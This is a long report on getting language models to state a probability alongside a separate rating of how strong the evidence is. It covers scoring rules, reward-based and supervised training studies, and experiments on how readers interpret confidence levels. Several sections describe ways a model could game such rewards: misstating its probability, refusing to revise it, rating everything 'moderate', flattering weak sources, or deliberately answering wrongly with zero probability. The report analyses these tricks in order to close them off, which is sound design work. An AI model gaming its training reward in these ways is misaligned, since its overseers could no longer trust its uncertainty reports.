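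Singh and colleagues show that such randomised scoring can elicit imprecise forecasts truthfully, despite the impossibility results for rules without randomness. Their result assumes that the forecaster really accepts the decision-maker's rule. In the illustration, someone who instead privately averages her range to 60 per cent, and judges every score by that figure, would do best to report "60 to 60" whichever way the coin lands. It is unclear whether a language model told to use a decision-maker's rule would do so.

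### Scoring a predicted revision

An election or an invasion has no second outcome, but the analyst's own later estimate can partly take its place. Suppose she says 70 per cent today and also predicts the squared change in her estimate over the next month. After the month, the grader can score her prediction without waiting for the event, by taking the squared difference between the predicted and actual squared changes. The mean minimises expected squared error, so she gets the best expected score by predicting the squared change she expects.

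Two of the forecasts that Friedman and Zeckhauser invented for the bin Laden decision both start at 70 per cent, but they would then call for very different predictions of how much the estimate will change. An analyst who thinks the estimate is equally likely to end up at 60, 70 or 80 per cent should predict a squared change of 0.007, or a typical move of 8 points. One who sees a 35 per cent chance of it rising to 100, a 15 per cent chance of it falling to 0, and otherwise no change should predict 0.105, or a typical move of 32 points.

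The weakness is that the analyst controls both numbers, so she can predict no change and then refuse to revise her estimate. Applying the Brier score to her later estimate discourages this but doesn't quite prevent it. Suppose she predicted no change and the evidence now justifies 50 per cent. If the two scores count equally, her best report is about 51 per cent, because a lie that small barely worsens her Brier score but still improves her score on revisions.

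It is cleaner to have someone else make the later estimate from the same evidence. For a language model, that could be a fresh copy that hasn't seen the first estimate. The copy's answers will vary somewhat between runs, so the grader should run it more than once to avoid mistaking that variation for the effect of new evidence.

Once outcomes are known, Brier scores can also be used to check for invented revisions. If both estimates are calibrated and the later one uses all the information used for the earlier one, the average squared revision equals the average improvement in the Brier score. Revisions of 20 points should therefore improve the score by 0.04. If an analyst revises her estimates by 20 points and her scores stay the same, the revisions were noise.

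Some theory supports grading people on how they learn. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, show that contracts based on predictions can distinguish experts from impostors when expertise consists of acquiring information and refining beliefs. However, these contracts test the person and do not grade each rating she gives.

Predicted revisions also measure only responsiveness, so an analyst who correctly expects to learn nothing more gets a perfect score even if her estimate rests on very little evidence.

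### Comparing errors at the same probability

A grader with a long record of settled claims could take all those that an analyst put at 70 per cent and group them by confidence rating. Suppose 70 of 100 high-confidence claims came true but only 55 of 100 low-confidence ones did. The analyst's low-confidence ratings would then have marked claims for which 70 per cent was too high, which the probabilities alone did not show.

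This test does not work for the best forecasters. If an analyst is calibrated within each confidence level, 70 per cent of the claims she gives a 70 per cent probability come true at both low and high confidence, and her average Brier score for them is 0.21 at both levels. She has already allowed for thin evidence when choosing the probability, perhaps by staying closer to the base rate, so her confidence rating does not help predict her errors. The rating could still accurately describe how much evidence she had.

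A difference between the groups therefore suggests that the probabilities are wrong. If the claims an analyst rates as 70 per cent likely with low confidence come true only 55 per cent of the time, she should start giving them a probability of 55 per cent, and the difference will disappear. If there is no difference, she may be well calibrated or may be assigning confidence ratings at random. The test also needs a lot of data, because with 100 claims in each group, a real gap of 10 percentage points is only about one and a half times its standard error.

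Rewarding the gap itself would be a mistake, because an analyst could widen it by labelling some claims "low confidence" and deliberately misstating their probabilities.

A grader can still detect thin evidence from the way errors cluster. Suppose an informant has a 75 per cent chance of being reliable. If he is, 90 per cent of his claims are true, and if he isn't, 10 per cent are. Each claim then has a 70 per cent chance of being true, and over many such informants about 70 per cent of claims will be true. But in a batch of ten claims from one informant, usually about nine are true or about one is. The chance that any two of his claims are both true is 61 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for two unrelated claims that each have a 70 per cent chance. A grader can ask for the probability that both are true and score it like any other probability, even though each claim has only one outcome.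 This works only where several claims depend on the same unknown, as they often do when a chatbot draws a whole answer from one document.

### Auditing the grounds

Somebody has to audit a confidence rating against published criteria, such as GRADE's, to find out whether the estimate rests on knowledge of the case or on assumptions about similar cases. Revisions to the estimate and errors in it don't show this.

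An audit scores a rating by the auditor's judgement instead of the outcome, so a forecaster gains by learning what auditors like to see. A model in particular could learn to describe one report as "several independent accounts", so the auditor has to read the sources instead of grading the description. This is slow, so most ratings will go unchecked. If an auditor checks one rating in twenty, the penalty for an unsupported rating has to be more than twenty times what the forecaster gained by giving it.

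## Training a model to report both

A developer can train a model by using a score as the reward. Several groups have done this for the probability that an answer is right. No published study appears to have trained a language model to add a separate rating of its evidence, although researchers have built some of the parts needed to do so.

### What developers ask for

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version, which groups its guidance under five values. One of these is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That description does not distinguish an improbable claim from a poorly supported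 one. An August update had added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

In an older version, dated 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) instructed models to express uncertainty whenever this would or should change what the user does, and to be more explicit when a mistake could do serious harm. Models were to use everyday phrases and avoid percentages unless asked for them. Some of the suggested phrases express probability, such as "I think", and others point to the evidence, such as "If my sources are correct".

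The examples in that version favour giving the grounds for an answer over simply hedging. One concerns an MD5 hash, a string of characters that a program calculates from a text. OpenAI approves of a model that gives the correct hash of "hello" and explains that it remembers the hash because it is widespread on the web. OpenAI finds a minor fault with a model that gives the same hash after "If I remember correctly". In another example, a user asks why one company wants to buy another, and a good answer mentions that there are reports but no official confirmation. That describes the evidence, but the advice does not ask for such a description alongside every probability.

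In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. But OpenAI has retired much of its detailed guidance on style, so the old phrases may not reflect what it wants now.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence and reasoning. Calibration concerns the probability, and openness about reasoning may also reveal the evidence, but the constitution has no separate scale for rating that evidence.

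### Rewarding an honest probability

In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Developers usually give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A wrong answer then gets the same reward as "I don't know", so training doesn't penalize wild guesses.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a probability, q, with each answer, and subtracted the Brier score from the usual reward:

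reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that gives a probability of 80 per cent scores 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 if its answer is right and 0 − 0.64 = −0.64 if it is wrong.

If the model states a probability q for an answer whose real chance of being right is p, its average reward is p² − (q − p)². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer with the highest p and stating q = p. When it does state q = p, the average reward is 0.64 for an answer with an 80 per cent chance of being right and 0.25 for one with a 50 per cent chance.

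The reward for correctness is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating a probability of zero. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded only calibration, could encourage this strategy, particularly in larger models. Under their own reward, the strategy earns 0, which is never better than an honest attempt.

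A logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, would not prevent the trick. With natural logarithms, an honest 50 per cent answer would earn an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so the model would do better by being wrong on purpose. The same would be true of any answer with less than about a 65 per cent chance of being right.

The reward also fits a ranking in OpenAI's 2025 advice, which puts a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. If "confident" means 100 per cent and "hedged" means 50 per cent, the four answers earn 1, 0.75, −0.25 and −1. Giving no answer would keep its place in the ranking with a score of 0.

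Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed both of these paragraphs for a third of the questions, one for another third, and neither for the rest. Every prompt contained eight paragraphs, so the model could not tell from the count whether a needed paragraph was missing. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated probability and accuracy, in percentage points.

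| Training | Right answers | Calibration error | Brier score | Right answers on six other tests | Calibration error on those tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Reward with the Brier term | 62.1% | 3 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 21 |

The second row shows the score a model would get if it gave every answer a probability of 100 per cent. The Brier term nearly eliminated that overconfidence on the questions used for training, with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar tests it halved the error, but the remaining gap of 21 points is large.

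Most of the improvement in the Brier score probably came from lowering the probabilities overall. A model that was right 62.1 per cent of the time and gave every answer a probability of 62.1 per cent would score about 0.235, not much worse than the trained model's 0.21. When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the trained model gave the right answer the higher probability only 69 per cent of the time.

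Prompting reduced calibration error far less than the reward did. When Damani and colleagues told the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty first, its error fell from 37 to 34 points. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 9 points even without that analysis.

They also had the model analyse the same answer several times, and its stated probability usually changed little. They call this low "uncertainty about uncertainty". It shows that the model is consistent, but not that its evidence is good.

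*RL-ARC* (2026) describes the closest method to training a model to report likelihood and confidence in the evidence separately. Its reward, also based on the Brier score, uses the confidence that a model states in its reasoning as well as in its answer. This could help users find weak arguments. But a model can reason perfectly from one unreliable document, so its confidence in its reasoning doesn't measure how reliable the evidence is.

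### Teaching by example

*Supervised training* shows a model the ratings it should give. In *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) derived these ratings from the model's own answers. They measured the agreement among repeated answers to each question and converted it into a probability of being right. For instance, if answers with 80 per cent agreement were right only 60 per cent of the time, the rating would be about 60 per cent.

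Researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini to rate its answer to a single question and, in a separate task, to choose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. On new trivia questions, training on the rating task cut the calibration error from 41 to 8 points.

The table shows how well the model did on subjects it had not trained on. The score for ratings is the AUROC, which measures how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. The score for comparisons is the chance that the model chose the question on which its repeated answers agreed more. Guessing would score 0.5 on both.

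| Test | Before training | Trained on ratings | Trained on comparisons | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, common misconceptions | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Ratings, medicine | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Ratings, law | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Comparisons, common misconceptions | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Comparisons, medicine | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Comparisons, law | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

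Skill on one task did not carry over to the other. Training on both worked best for GPT-4.1 mini, but for Llama 3.1 70B it improved only the ratings.

This result makes it less likely that training a model to give good probabilities will also teach it to rate its evidence well. Steyvers and colleagues' two tasks both concern the chance of a right answer, yet the model had to learn them separately. A rating of evidence is about something else, so it will almost certainly need its own labels.

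ConfTuner, another supervised method from 2025, doesn't need repeated answers. The model assigns a probability to each rating it could write, from 0 to 100, and the training penalty is the average Brier score of those ratings, weighted by their probabilities. These probabilities can't serve as a second-order curve, though they resemble one, because any spread in them adds to the penalty. This is Bengs and colleagues' objection to averaged Brier scores. A model split evenly between writing 60 and 80 gets a penalty 0.01 higher than one that always writes 70, so training pushes it towards a single rating even when it has little evidence.

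### Four possible targets for the evidence rating

A developer who wants a second statement has to decide what it should predict:

| Target | Where labels come from | What the model would learn | How it could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of repeated outcomes | Two or more independent outcomes for each question | How much the chances vary among cases it cannot tell apart | Favour claims on which every check agrees |
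| Size of a later revision | Estimates from before and after further reading | How far more documents would move its estimate | Refuse to revise, or distort the original estimate |
| Disagreement among informed sources | Estimates from several experts who have read the same file | Where competent people differ | Recognise topics that sound controversial |
| Ratings by experts or by rubric | Auditors who apply published criteria | How auditors rate evidence | Say "moderate", or describe weak sources flatteringly |

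Researchers have trained models on repeated outcomes, as Johnson and colleagues did with pairs of answers. A second check of a settled fact always agrees with the first, so a developer might be tempted to use the model's own repeated answers instead. If the reward favoured agreement, the model could earn it by giving the same answer every time, true or not.

Training on *disagreement* remains a proposal for this purpose. Suppose five specialists read the same file and put one claim at 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80 per cent, and another at 45, 60, 70, 80 and 95. Both averages are 70 per cent, but the standard deviations are 7 and 17 points, and the model would learn to predict these standard deviations. Because specialists are expensive, several strong models could stand in for them, but models trained on much the same text may share the same mistakes. To catch a model that only recognises controversial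 topics, the developer could include some claims that specialists agree about and others that they dispute, all on the same topic.

Researchers have only partly tried *expert ratings*. Lacombe and colleagues trained a small model on the climate panel's sentences but did not give it the underlying research, so it presumably learned how climate scientists write. A developer could prevent this by giving the model the studies and pairing the same claim with strong studies in one example and weak ones in another.

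The easiest way for a model to cheat on expert ratings is to rate everything "moderate", which American analysts already seem to do in most of their reports. If auditors rate 60 per cent of the training claims as moderate, and each match scores 1, a model that always answers "moderate" averages 0.6 per claim without reading anything. With equal numbers of claims rated low, moderate and high, it would average only a third.

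Penalising large misses more heavily makes the problem worse. Suppose the levels count as 1, 2 and 3, and the penalty is the squared difference from the auditor's rating. If the model assigns a 50% probability to low and 50% to high, choosing either level gives an average penalty of 2. Choosing "moderate" gives a penalty of only 1, although the model assigns that rating zero probability. A better method is to have the model report a probability for each level and apply the Brier score to all three.

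Another remedy is to show the model two claims with the same probability and ask which has the better evidence. The model then can't answer "moderate" or infer the answer from the probability. Given what Steyvers and colleagues found, though, the model would have to train on single ratings as well as comparisons.

### A training example with a missing document

The *size of a later revision* is also untried as a training target, but it could be measured by restoring the paragraphs missing from Damani and colleagues' questions and recording how much the model's estimate changes.

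Suppose a developer invents a town, so that the model cannot have learned about it in training, and asks when the town's railway bridge opened. The prompt contains eight paragraphs, including one from a local history that says the bridge opened "a year or so" after the station, which dates from 1910. The developer leaves out the railway company's opening notice, which gives the exact year.

The model has to give an answer, a probability, and the chance that its probability would move by more than 20 percentage points if it read the rest of the file. The developer shows users this chance as a confidence level, which is low if the chance is above 50 per cent, moderate from 20 to 50, and high below 20. The model answers 1911, with a probability of 60 per cent and an 80 per cent chance of such a move. A user would see "60 per cent, low confidence".

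The developer then adds the notice and gives the whole file to five copies of the model that have not seen the original answer. The notice gives the year as 1911, and the copies' average probability for that year is 97 per cent, 37 points higher than before.

The developer can now score both statements. The answer was right, so the stated probability of 0.6 scores 1 − (0.6 − 1)², or 0.84. The model gave a 0.8 chance of a large move, and the move happened, so the developer subtracts a Brier penalty of (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. The total is 0.80.

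In another version of the file, the notice gives 1912. The prompt is the same, so the model answers 1911 again, but after reading the notice the copies put the probability of 1911 at only 3 per cent. The wrong answer earns −0.36. The penalty for the confidence statement is again only 0.04, because the estimate has moved by 57 points. The low confidence rating was right whichever way the missing evidence pointed.

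The training set also needs files where nothing important is missing. Here the notice is in the prompt from the start, and the paragraph that the developer adds later is about a bakery. The estimate starts at 97 per cent and stays there. The table shows the penalties for the confidence statement alone:

| Chance of a large move that the model states | Notice missing | Notice present | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
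| Always 80% (low confidence) | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Always 35% (moderate) | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Always 10% (high) | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| 80% when the notice is missing, 10% when it is present | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

"Moderate" is the best of the three fixed ratings, but a model that detects what is missing does about ten times better. This advantage depends on the mix of files. If important documents were missing from 90 per cent of them, the average penalty for a model that always reported "90 per cent" would be only 0.09, and further learning could reduce it only slightly.

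### Closing the loopholes

This reward still has a serious loophole. Suppose the model's honest estimate is 70 per cent, and it gives the missing document a 70 per cent chance of raising this to 85 per cent and a 30 per cent chance of lowering it to 35. Only the fall exceeds 20 points and counts as a large move, so an honest model reports a 30 per cent chance of a large move and receives an average penalty of 0.21. If it instead reports its estimate as 64 per cent, both moves exceed 20 points. It can then predict a large move with certainty and avoid that penalty, while the false estimate adds only 0.0036 to its average penalty.

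The developer can close the loophole by training the model to predict how far a frozen copy of itself will revise an estimate after reading the missing document. Both the original and revised estimates come from the frozen copy, so the model being trained cannot affect the result by misreporting its own probability or refusing to revise it. The developer would have to replace the frozen copy from time to time, because as the model improves, it will react to documents differently from its older version.

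A model could also learn which documents the developer tends to remove. If the developer always removes the opening notice, the model might report low confidence whenever it sees no notice, even when three other records settle the date. Removing different kinds of documents would help, as would sometimes removing one that only repeats the others.

A model that passed all these tests would still have learned only responsiveness, so it could report "high confidence" in a guess about when a bridge opened, even if nobody recorded the date. For such questions the developer also needs a label from an auditor. The model should then report the two separately, as in "Further reading is unlikely to change this estimate, but it rests on one undated recollection."

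## How readers interpret the two statements

A model that reports "60 per cent, low confidence" helps its user only if she understands that the first part gives the likelihood and the second describes the evidence behind it. Experiments with intelligence reports and weather forecasts suggest that people respond fairly sensibly when they read a plain description of the evidence's strengths or weaknesses. When they see only a level such as "low confidence", they often treat it as a lower probability.

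### Plain descriptions of the evidence

In August 2016, Friedman and Zeckhauser surveyed 223 people at the National War College, an American school for mid-career national security staff. Each read three invented cases: a raid to free hostages who might not be in the compound, a drone strike on a man who might not be a terrorist, and limits on air travel to stop a bomb plot that might not be real.

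Every case gave a probability, set at random to one of two values 15 percentage points apart. The hostages, for instance, had a 60 or a 75 per cent chance of being in the compound. Three statements followed, one for each of Friedman and Zeckhauser's components of confidence. They said that the analysts had little or a lot of reliable evidence, that they disagreed significantly or minimally, and that they thought further work could or would not substantially change their estimate. Respondents rated their agreement with four statements about the decision on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows how much each change in the briefing moved the average answer, according to Friedman and Zeckhauser's supplement. Asterisks mark effects that were not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

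| Change in the briefing | Approve the action | Gather more information first | Acting is ethically problematic | Hard to defend in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 15 points higher | +0.82 | −0.53 | −0.38 | −0.51 |
| More reliable evidence | +0.25* | −0.28 | −0.28 | −0.46 |
| Less disagreement | +0.39 | −0.46 | −0.30 | −0.38 |
| Less room for the estimate to change | +0.27 | −0.59 | −0.05* | −0.14* |

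If the effects are additive, improving all three components would raise support for the action by 0.91 points, slightly more than the higher probability did. It would also reduce worries about defending the action in public by 0.98 points, nearly twice the effect of the higher probability.

Room for change had a larger effect than anything else on respondents' answers about whether to gather more information, and almost none on their answers about whether acting was ethical. This suggests that they didn't use the three statements only to adjust the probability in their heads. If they had, each statement should have moved the four answers in roughly the same proportions as the probability did.

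Reliable evidence mattered most for defending the decision in public, which fits President Bush's reasoning about al-Kibar. Friedman and Zeckhauser expected disagreement to matter most for ethics and politics too, but its largest effect was on the wish to gather more information. The average ratings for that question show when it mattered:

| | Estimate could change | Estimate unlikely to change |
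|---|---|---|
| Significant disagreement | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Minimal disagreement | 5.19 | 4.31 |

When the analysts thought their estimate could change, respondents wanted to wait whether or not the analysts disagreed. When the estimate was unlikely to change, disagreement raised respondents' wish to wait by 0.70 points. Friedman and Zeckhauser infer that people first ask whether waiting will teach them anything, and then whether the experts agree.

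The rule is sensible only up to a point, because even in the bottom right-hand cell the average is above 4, the middle of the scale. Respondents still leaned towards gathering information that the analysts did not expect to help. They may have doubted that the analysts could predict how much they would learn. They also lost nothing by choosing "gather more information" in a survey, whereas a president may lose the hostages by waiting.

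### Forecasters rating their own estimates

The officers were reading other people's estimates, but in June 2016 Friedman and Zeckhauser had asked 1,000 people recruited online to make their own. Each person answered ten of twenty questions about events such as the American election and Britain's exit from the European Union. After giving a probability, they rated on five-point scales whether they could defend it with reliable information, whether reasonable people could give very different answers, and whether further study could change their answer.

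Respondents gave all three ratings the same value, once the scales ran in the same direction, for only 17 per cent of the forecasts. For 25 per cent, the highest and lowest ratings were at least three points apart. The correlations between the ratings were moderate:

| Pair of ratings | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Reliability of evidence and range of reasonable opinion | 0.27 |
| Reliability of evidence and responsiveness to new information | 0.34 |
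| Range of reasonable opinion and responsiveness to new information | 0.53 |

Respondents ticking boxes at random would also produce ratings that differ, so Friedman and Zeckhauser checked whether particular questions produced particular patterns. They held constant the respondent, how far the probability was from 50 per cent, and the other two ratings. About 65 per cent of the remaining differences between questions were statistically significant, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance. For example, when asked whether Hillary Clinton would win, people claimed unusually good evidence and little room to change their minds, but accepted that others could reasonably disagree.

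The reliability ratings were still related to the probabilities, however. In the same analysis, forecasters who gave a probability of 0 or 100 per cent rated their evidence about one point more reliable, on the five-point scale, than those who gave 50 per cent. Some of that difference is reasonable, since good evidence often settles a question. But these forecasters spent less than an hour a day on political news, and nobody checked whether they had the evidence they claimed or whether further study would have changed their answers.

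### When readers see only a level

Intelligence reports usually give a confidence level instead of three descriptive statements. Duke (2023), in *Probability and confidence*, tested several ways of presenting this level. Participants read judgments about three overseas military operations, put numbers on them, and said whether they would approve or delay each operation. Some saw only the words for probability and confidence. Others also saw a table translating the probability words into numbers. In a third version, the ranges in the table depended on the confidence level, so "likely" might mean 60 to 75 per cent with high confidence and 45 to 90 with low. A fourth version put such a range in the text.

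Tables and ranges helped people interpret the probability words, but not the confidence levels. Readers who understand "low confidence" should give a wider interval around their estimate, but participants did not do this correctly, even when the ranges they saw already varied with the confidence level. Their decisions about the operations did not properly reflect the confidence level either.

Duke also tried telling participants where the analyst's uncertainty came from. In the third experiment, with 510 participants, this made their approval of the operations follow the confidence level more closely.

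Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, identified a likely reason readers have trouble interpreting the two statements. They asked readers, including 41 intelligence analysts, to translate words for probability and confidence into numbers. Both analysts and lay readers confused probability with confidence. The confidence terms shifted their numerical intervals up or down more than they changed the intervals' width.

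A reader who takes "likely" to mean 60 to 80 per cent might widen that range to 45 to 90 on learning that the analysts have low confidence. A reader who confuses confidence with likelihood might instead lower the range to 45 to 65, and so treat a probable event as only slightly more likely than not. Directive 203 tries to prevent this confusion by keeping likelihood and confidence terms out of the same sentence.

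Readers who let low confidence change their estimate of the likelihood are not always making a mistake. A reader with good information of her own should give less weight to an estimate based on poor evidence, and a reader who suspects the analysts of overconfidence should move the estimate towards 50 per cent. Readers' responses to a judgment of "unlikely, low confidence" would distinguish these reasons from simple confusion, because a reader correcting for overconfidence would raise the probability, while one who takes "low" to mean "less probable" would lower it.

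When Irwin and Mandel asked for a best estimate and its limits at slightly different times, about a quarter of the analysts and more than half of the lay readers gave incoherent numbers even for the probability words "likely" and "unlikely". Most people in both groups thought numbers were more informative than words. Most lay readers also preferred numbers, but the analysts were about evenly split.

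### Why both sets of results can hold

Friedman and Zeckhauser's respondents seem to have grasped distinctions that Duke's missed, but the two had different tasks:

| | Friedman and Zeckhauser's first experiment | Duke's experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Probability shown | An exact percentage | A phrase, sometimes with a numerical range |
| Confidence shown | Three plain statements about evidence, disagreement and room for change | A level, with its source added in some versions |
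| What counted as success | Answers that moved, on average, when a statement changed | Intervals and decisions that matched the level |

An officer who reads "Further work could substantially change this estimate" can see why she might wait, which she can't see from "low confidence". Duke's third experiment supports this explanation, because participants made better decisions when they learned the source of the uncertainty.

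Duke's standard was also stricter. Average support for waiting can rise by half a point even if many readers ignore the statement and others overreact to it. To give the right interval, each reader has to know that confidence relates to the interval's width, which is a fairly technical idea.

The standard for decisions is also open to dispute. Under expected-utility theory, a reader who cannot get more information is right to ignore the confidence level.

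The explanation is plausible but untested, since the experiments also differed in their participants and scenarios. A cleaner test would show half of one group the phrase "low confidence" and the other half "little reliable evidence", and keep everything else the same.

### Frost forecasts for alpaca farmers

In *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, Padilla, Powell and colleagues (2021) measured how people act when a choice costs money. Ninety online participants managed an aid budget for alpaca farmers in Peru. On each of 48 nights, they could send blankets for $1,000. If they sent none and the temperature fell below 32°F (0°C), they lost $6,000. They received a small bonus that depended on how much of the budget remained.

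The forecast showed 20 dots spread over the possible temperatures, each standing for a 5 per cent chance. Blankets are worth sending when the chance of frost exceeds 1,000/6,000, or about 17 per cent, so a participant should send them if at least four dots are at or below freezing. With the spread in this experiment, participants should keep the money instead once the average forecast rises above 33.94°F.

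For the first 12 nights, participants saw only the dots, and they took more risk than was optimal. For the other 36, they also saw a line stating that the forecasters had high, medium or low confidence in the forecast. Participants still sent blankets at warmer forecasts when the confidence rating was lower. With low confidence, they were more cautious than the dots alone justified.

Some extra caution makes sense if "low confidence" means that the real spread of temperatures is wider than the picture shows, because frost is then more likely than the dots suggest. Raising the standard deviation from 2 to 3°F moves the best switching point up by about 1°F. About half the participants moved their switching point by less than that between the unrated and low-confidence forecasts, and 17 moved it by more than 2°F. Someone who started at the best point and moved up by 2°F would buy blankets when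 the chance of frost was 2.4 per cent.

Padilla and colleagues told participants in the instructions that confidence might be low because the forecast was for a remote area the scientists had not covered before, and they lacked some of the information they needed. This explanation may be why these readers used the confidence levels better than Duke's readers did. But we can't tell from their choices whether they imagined a wider spread of temperatures or a colder night, since both call for more blankets.

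Oddly, a high confidence rating also made people more cautious than no rating. Seeing a rating may have reminded them that forecasts can be wrong. The unrated forecasts always came first, so practice could also explain some of the difference. This doesn't affect the comparison of high, medium and low ratings, which appeared in random order.

A second experiment also varied the spread of the dots. The spread affected decisions more than the written rating did, perhaps because a picture is harder to overlook than a line of text. The ratings still made people more cautious on average, but depending on the spread, between 32 and 41 per cent of participants took more risk with a low-confidence forecast than with an unrated one. People trusted low-confidence forecasts least, but their trust hardly depended on the spread.

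### Words, shades and thickness

A picture can also show a probability without words or numbers. Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, gave 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets charts with lines linking twelve people to an insurgent group. Each link showed how likely the person was to be a member through a phrase such as "highly unlikely", the line's darkness or its thickness. Participants converted each likelihood into a percentage.

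| | Words | Darkness | Thickness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to the intended probability (1 is perfect) | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Same answer when the link appeared again | 84% | 63% | 54% |
| Average gap between the highest and lowest reading of one link | 64 points | 56 points | 53 points |

Words did significantly better than thickness on the first two measures, but not significantly better than darkness. People disagreed widely in how they read all three. "Remote chance" means at most 5 per cent on the British yardstick. Its median reading was 30 per cent, higher than the 10 per cent for "highly unlikely". English was not the participants' first language, so native speakers might do better.

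These charts showed only probability. Without any instructions, 81 per cent of participants took darker links to mean a higher probability. If a chart fades a line or bar to show weak evidence, readers could therefore think the probability is low, the same confusion that "low confidence" can cause.

### What people hear when an AI system hedges

With chatbots, there is already a gap between what the model knows and what users think it knows. Steyvers and colleagues, who also ran the training experiments on GPT-4.1 mini, found in separate work that users systematically overestimate the accuracy of models' answers. Longer explanations made users more confident whether or not the answers were more accurate, according to the summary by Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*

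Petridis and colleagues studied a different gap, between what a model and its reader mean by the same word. In August 2026 they reported how 19 models, the newest of them GPT-5.5, translated eleven phrases into percentages, and compared the results with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the phrases in the same order as people. Their percentages almost exactly matched people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but were higher for most of the other phrases. "Possible" averaged about 51 per cent for the models and 37 for people.

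The average values of "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85 per cent for people and about 96 per cent for the models, so the models' figures for these two words are about 5 points higher on average. If a model calls a side effect "unlikely", a patient may therefore assume a smaller risk than the number the model attaches to the word. The gap between models and people seemed slightly larger for negative words than for positive ones, but Petridis and colleagues treat this as only suggestive.

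They also asked each model to turn a number into a phrase and then, in a new query, to turn the phrase back into a number. GPT-5.5 missed the original by 4.5 points on average, Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 15. Four small models missed by more than 26, which is worse than answering 50 every time. Writing the number in the answer avoids both problems.

Models also have trouble interpreting expressions of uncertainty. Petridis and colleagues cite work by Belem and others in which a model gave the same phrase a higher number when it described a statement the model believed. People do this too, but much less. An agent reading another agent's report could therefore mistake its own opinion for the other agent's.

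Petridis and colleagues tested only probability words, and Steyvers and colleagues found overestimates of how likely an answer is to be right. Neither result shows how users would interpret a separate rating of the evidence, so any guidance on that has to come from the experiments on officers, analysts and forecasts.

### One answer in three formats

Suppose the town council in the railway-bridge example wants to put the opening date on a plaque. A chatbot that has not seen the opening notice could answer in any of these ways:

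| Format | Answer |
|---|---|
| Probability and level | There is a 60 per cent chance that the bridge opened in 1911. My confidence in this estimate is low. |
| Probability and range | There is a 60 per cent chance that the bridge opened in 1911, though estimates from 30 to 85 per cent would be reasonable. |
| Probability and main gap | There is a 60 per cent chance that the bridge opened in 1911. I have not seen the railway company's opening notice, which should give the year. |

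The *level* is the shortest option, and software can sort thousands of answers by it. Padilla and colleagues' participants kept high, medium and low in the right order, and acted more carefully as the rating fell. But Irwin and Mandel's results suggest that some councillors would read "60 per cent, low confidence" as 50 per cent or less. They might then leave the date off the plaque when they should be looking for the notice.

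Most of Irwin and Mandel's readers found numbers more informative, which favours the *range*. In Duke's experiments, a numerical range in the text helped people interpret phrases such as "likely", but a range would provide little of that benefit here because the answer already gives an exact percentage. Ranges that varied with the confidence level also did not teach Duke's participants what the level meant. Participants in Padilla and colleagues' second experiment responded strongly to the spread of dots, but that result does not easily apply here. A wider spread of temperatures changes the chance of frost, whereas a wider range around 60 per cent does not change the 60 per cent chance that 1911 is correct.

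Duke's third experiment supports naming the *main gap*, since decisions improved when readers learned where the uncertainty came from. Friedman and Zeckhauser's first experiment also supports it, because officers responded to plain statements about the evidence and gave most weight to room for change when deciding whether to wait. This support is indirect, however, because Friedman and Zeckhauser's statements were general, such as having little reliable evidence, and did not name a missing document. Naming the gap also makes the answer longer, and Steyvers and colleagues found that length by itself makes users more confident. A model that described its gap at length might therefore reassure the council.

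A test could compare the three. Suppose users earn £10 for a plaque with the right date, lose £10 for a wrong one, and get nothing if they leave the date off. If the chatbot's date is 60 per cent likely to be right, they should pay up to £4 to see a missing notice that settles the year, but nothing for another search if the chatbot has already read every surviving record.

A user who keeps the two statements apart will put the chance of 1911 at 60 per cent in both cases, but pay only when the notice is missing. A user who confuses them will give a lower chance when the evidence is poor. Some users should see an equally long but uninformative sentence, such as a remark about the bridge's colour, to separate the effect of the gap from the effect of length.
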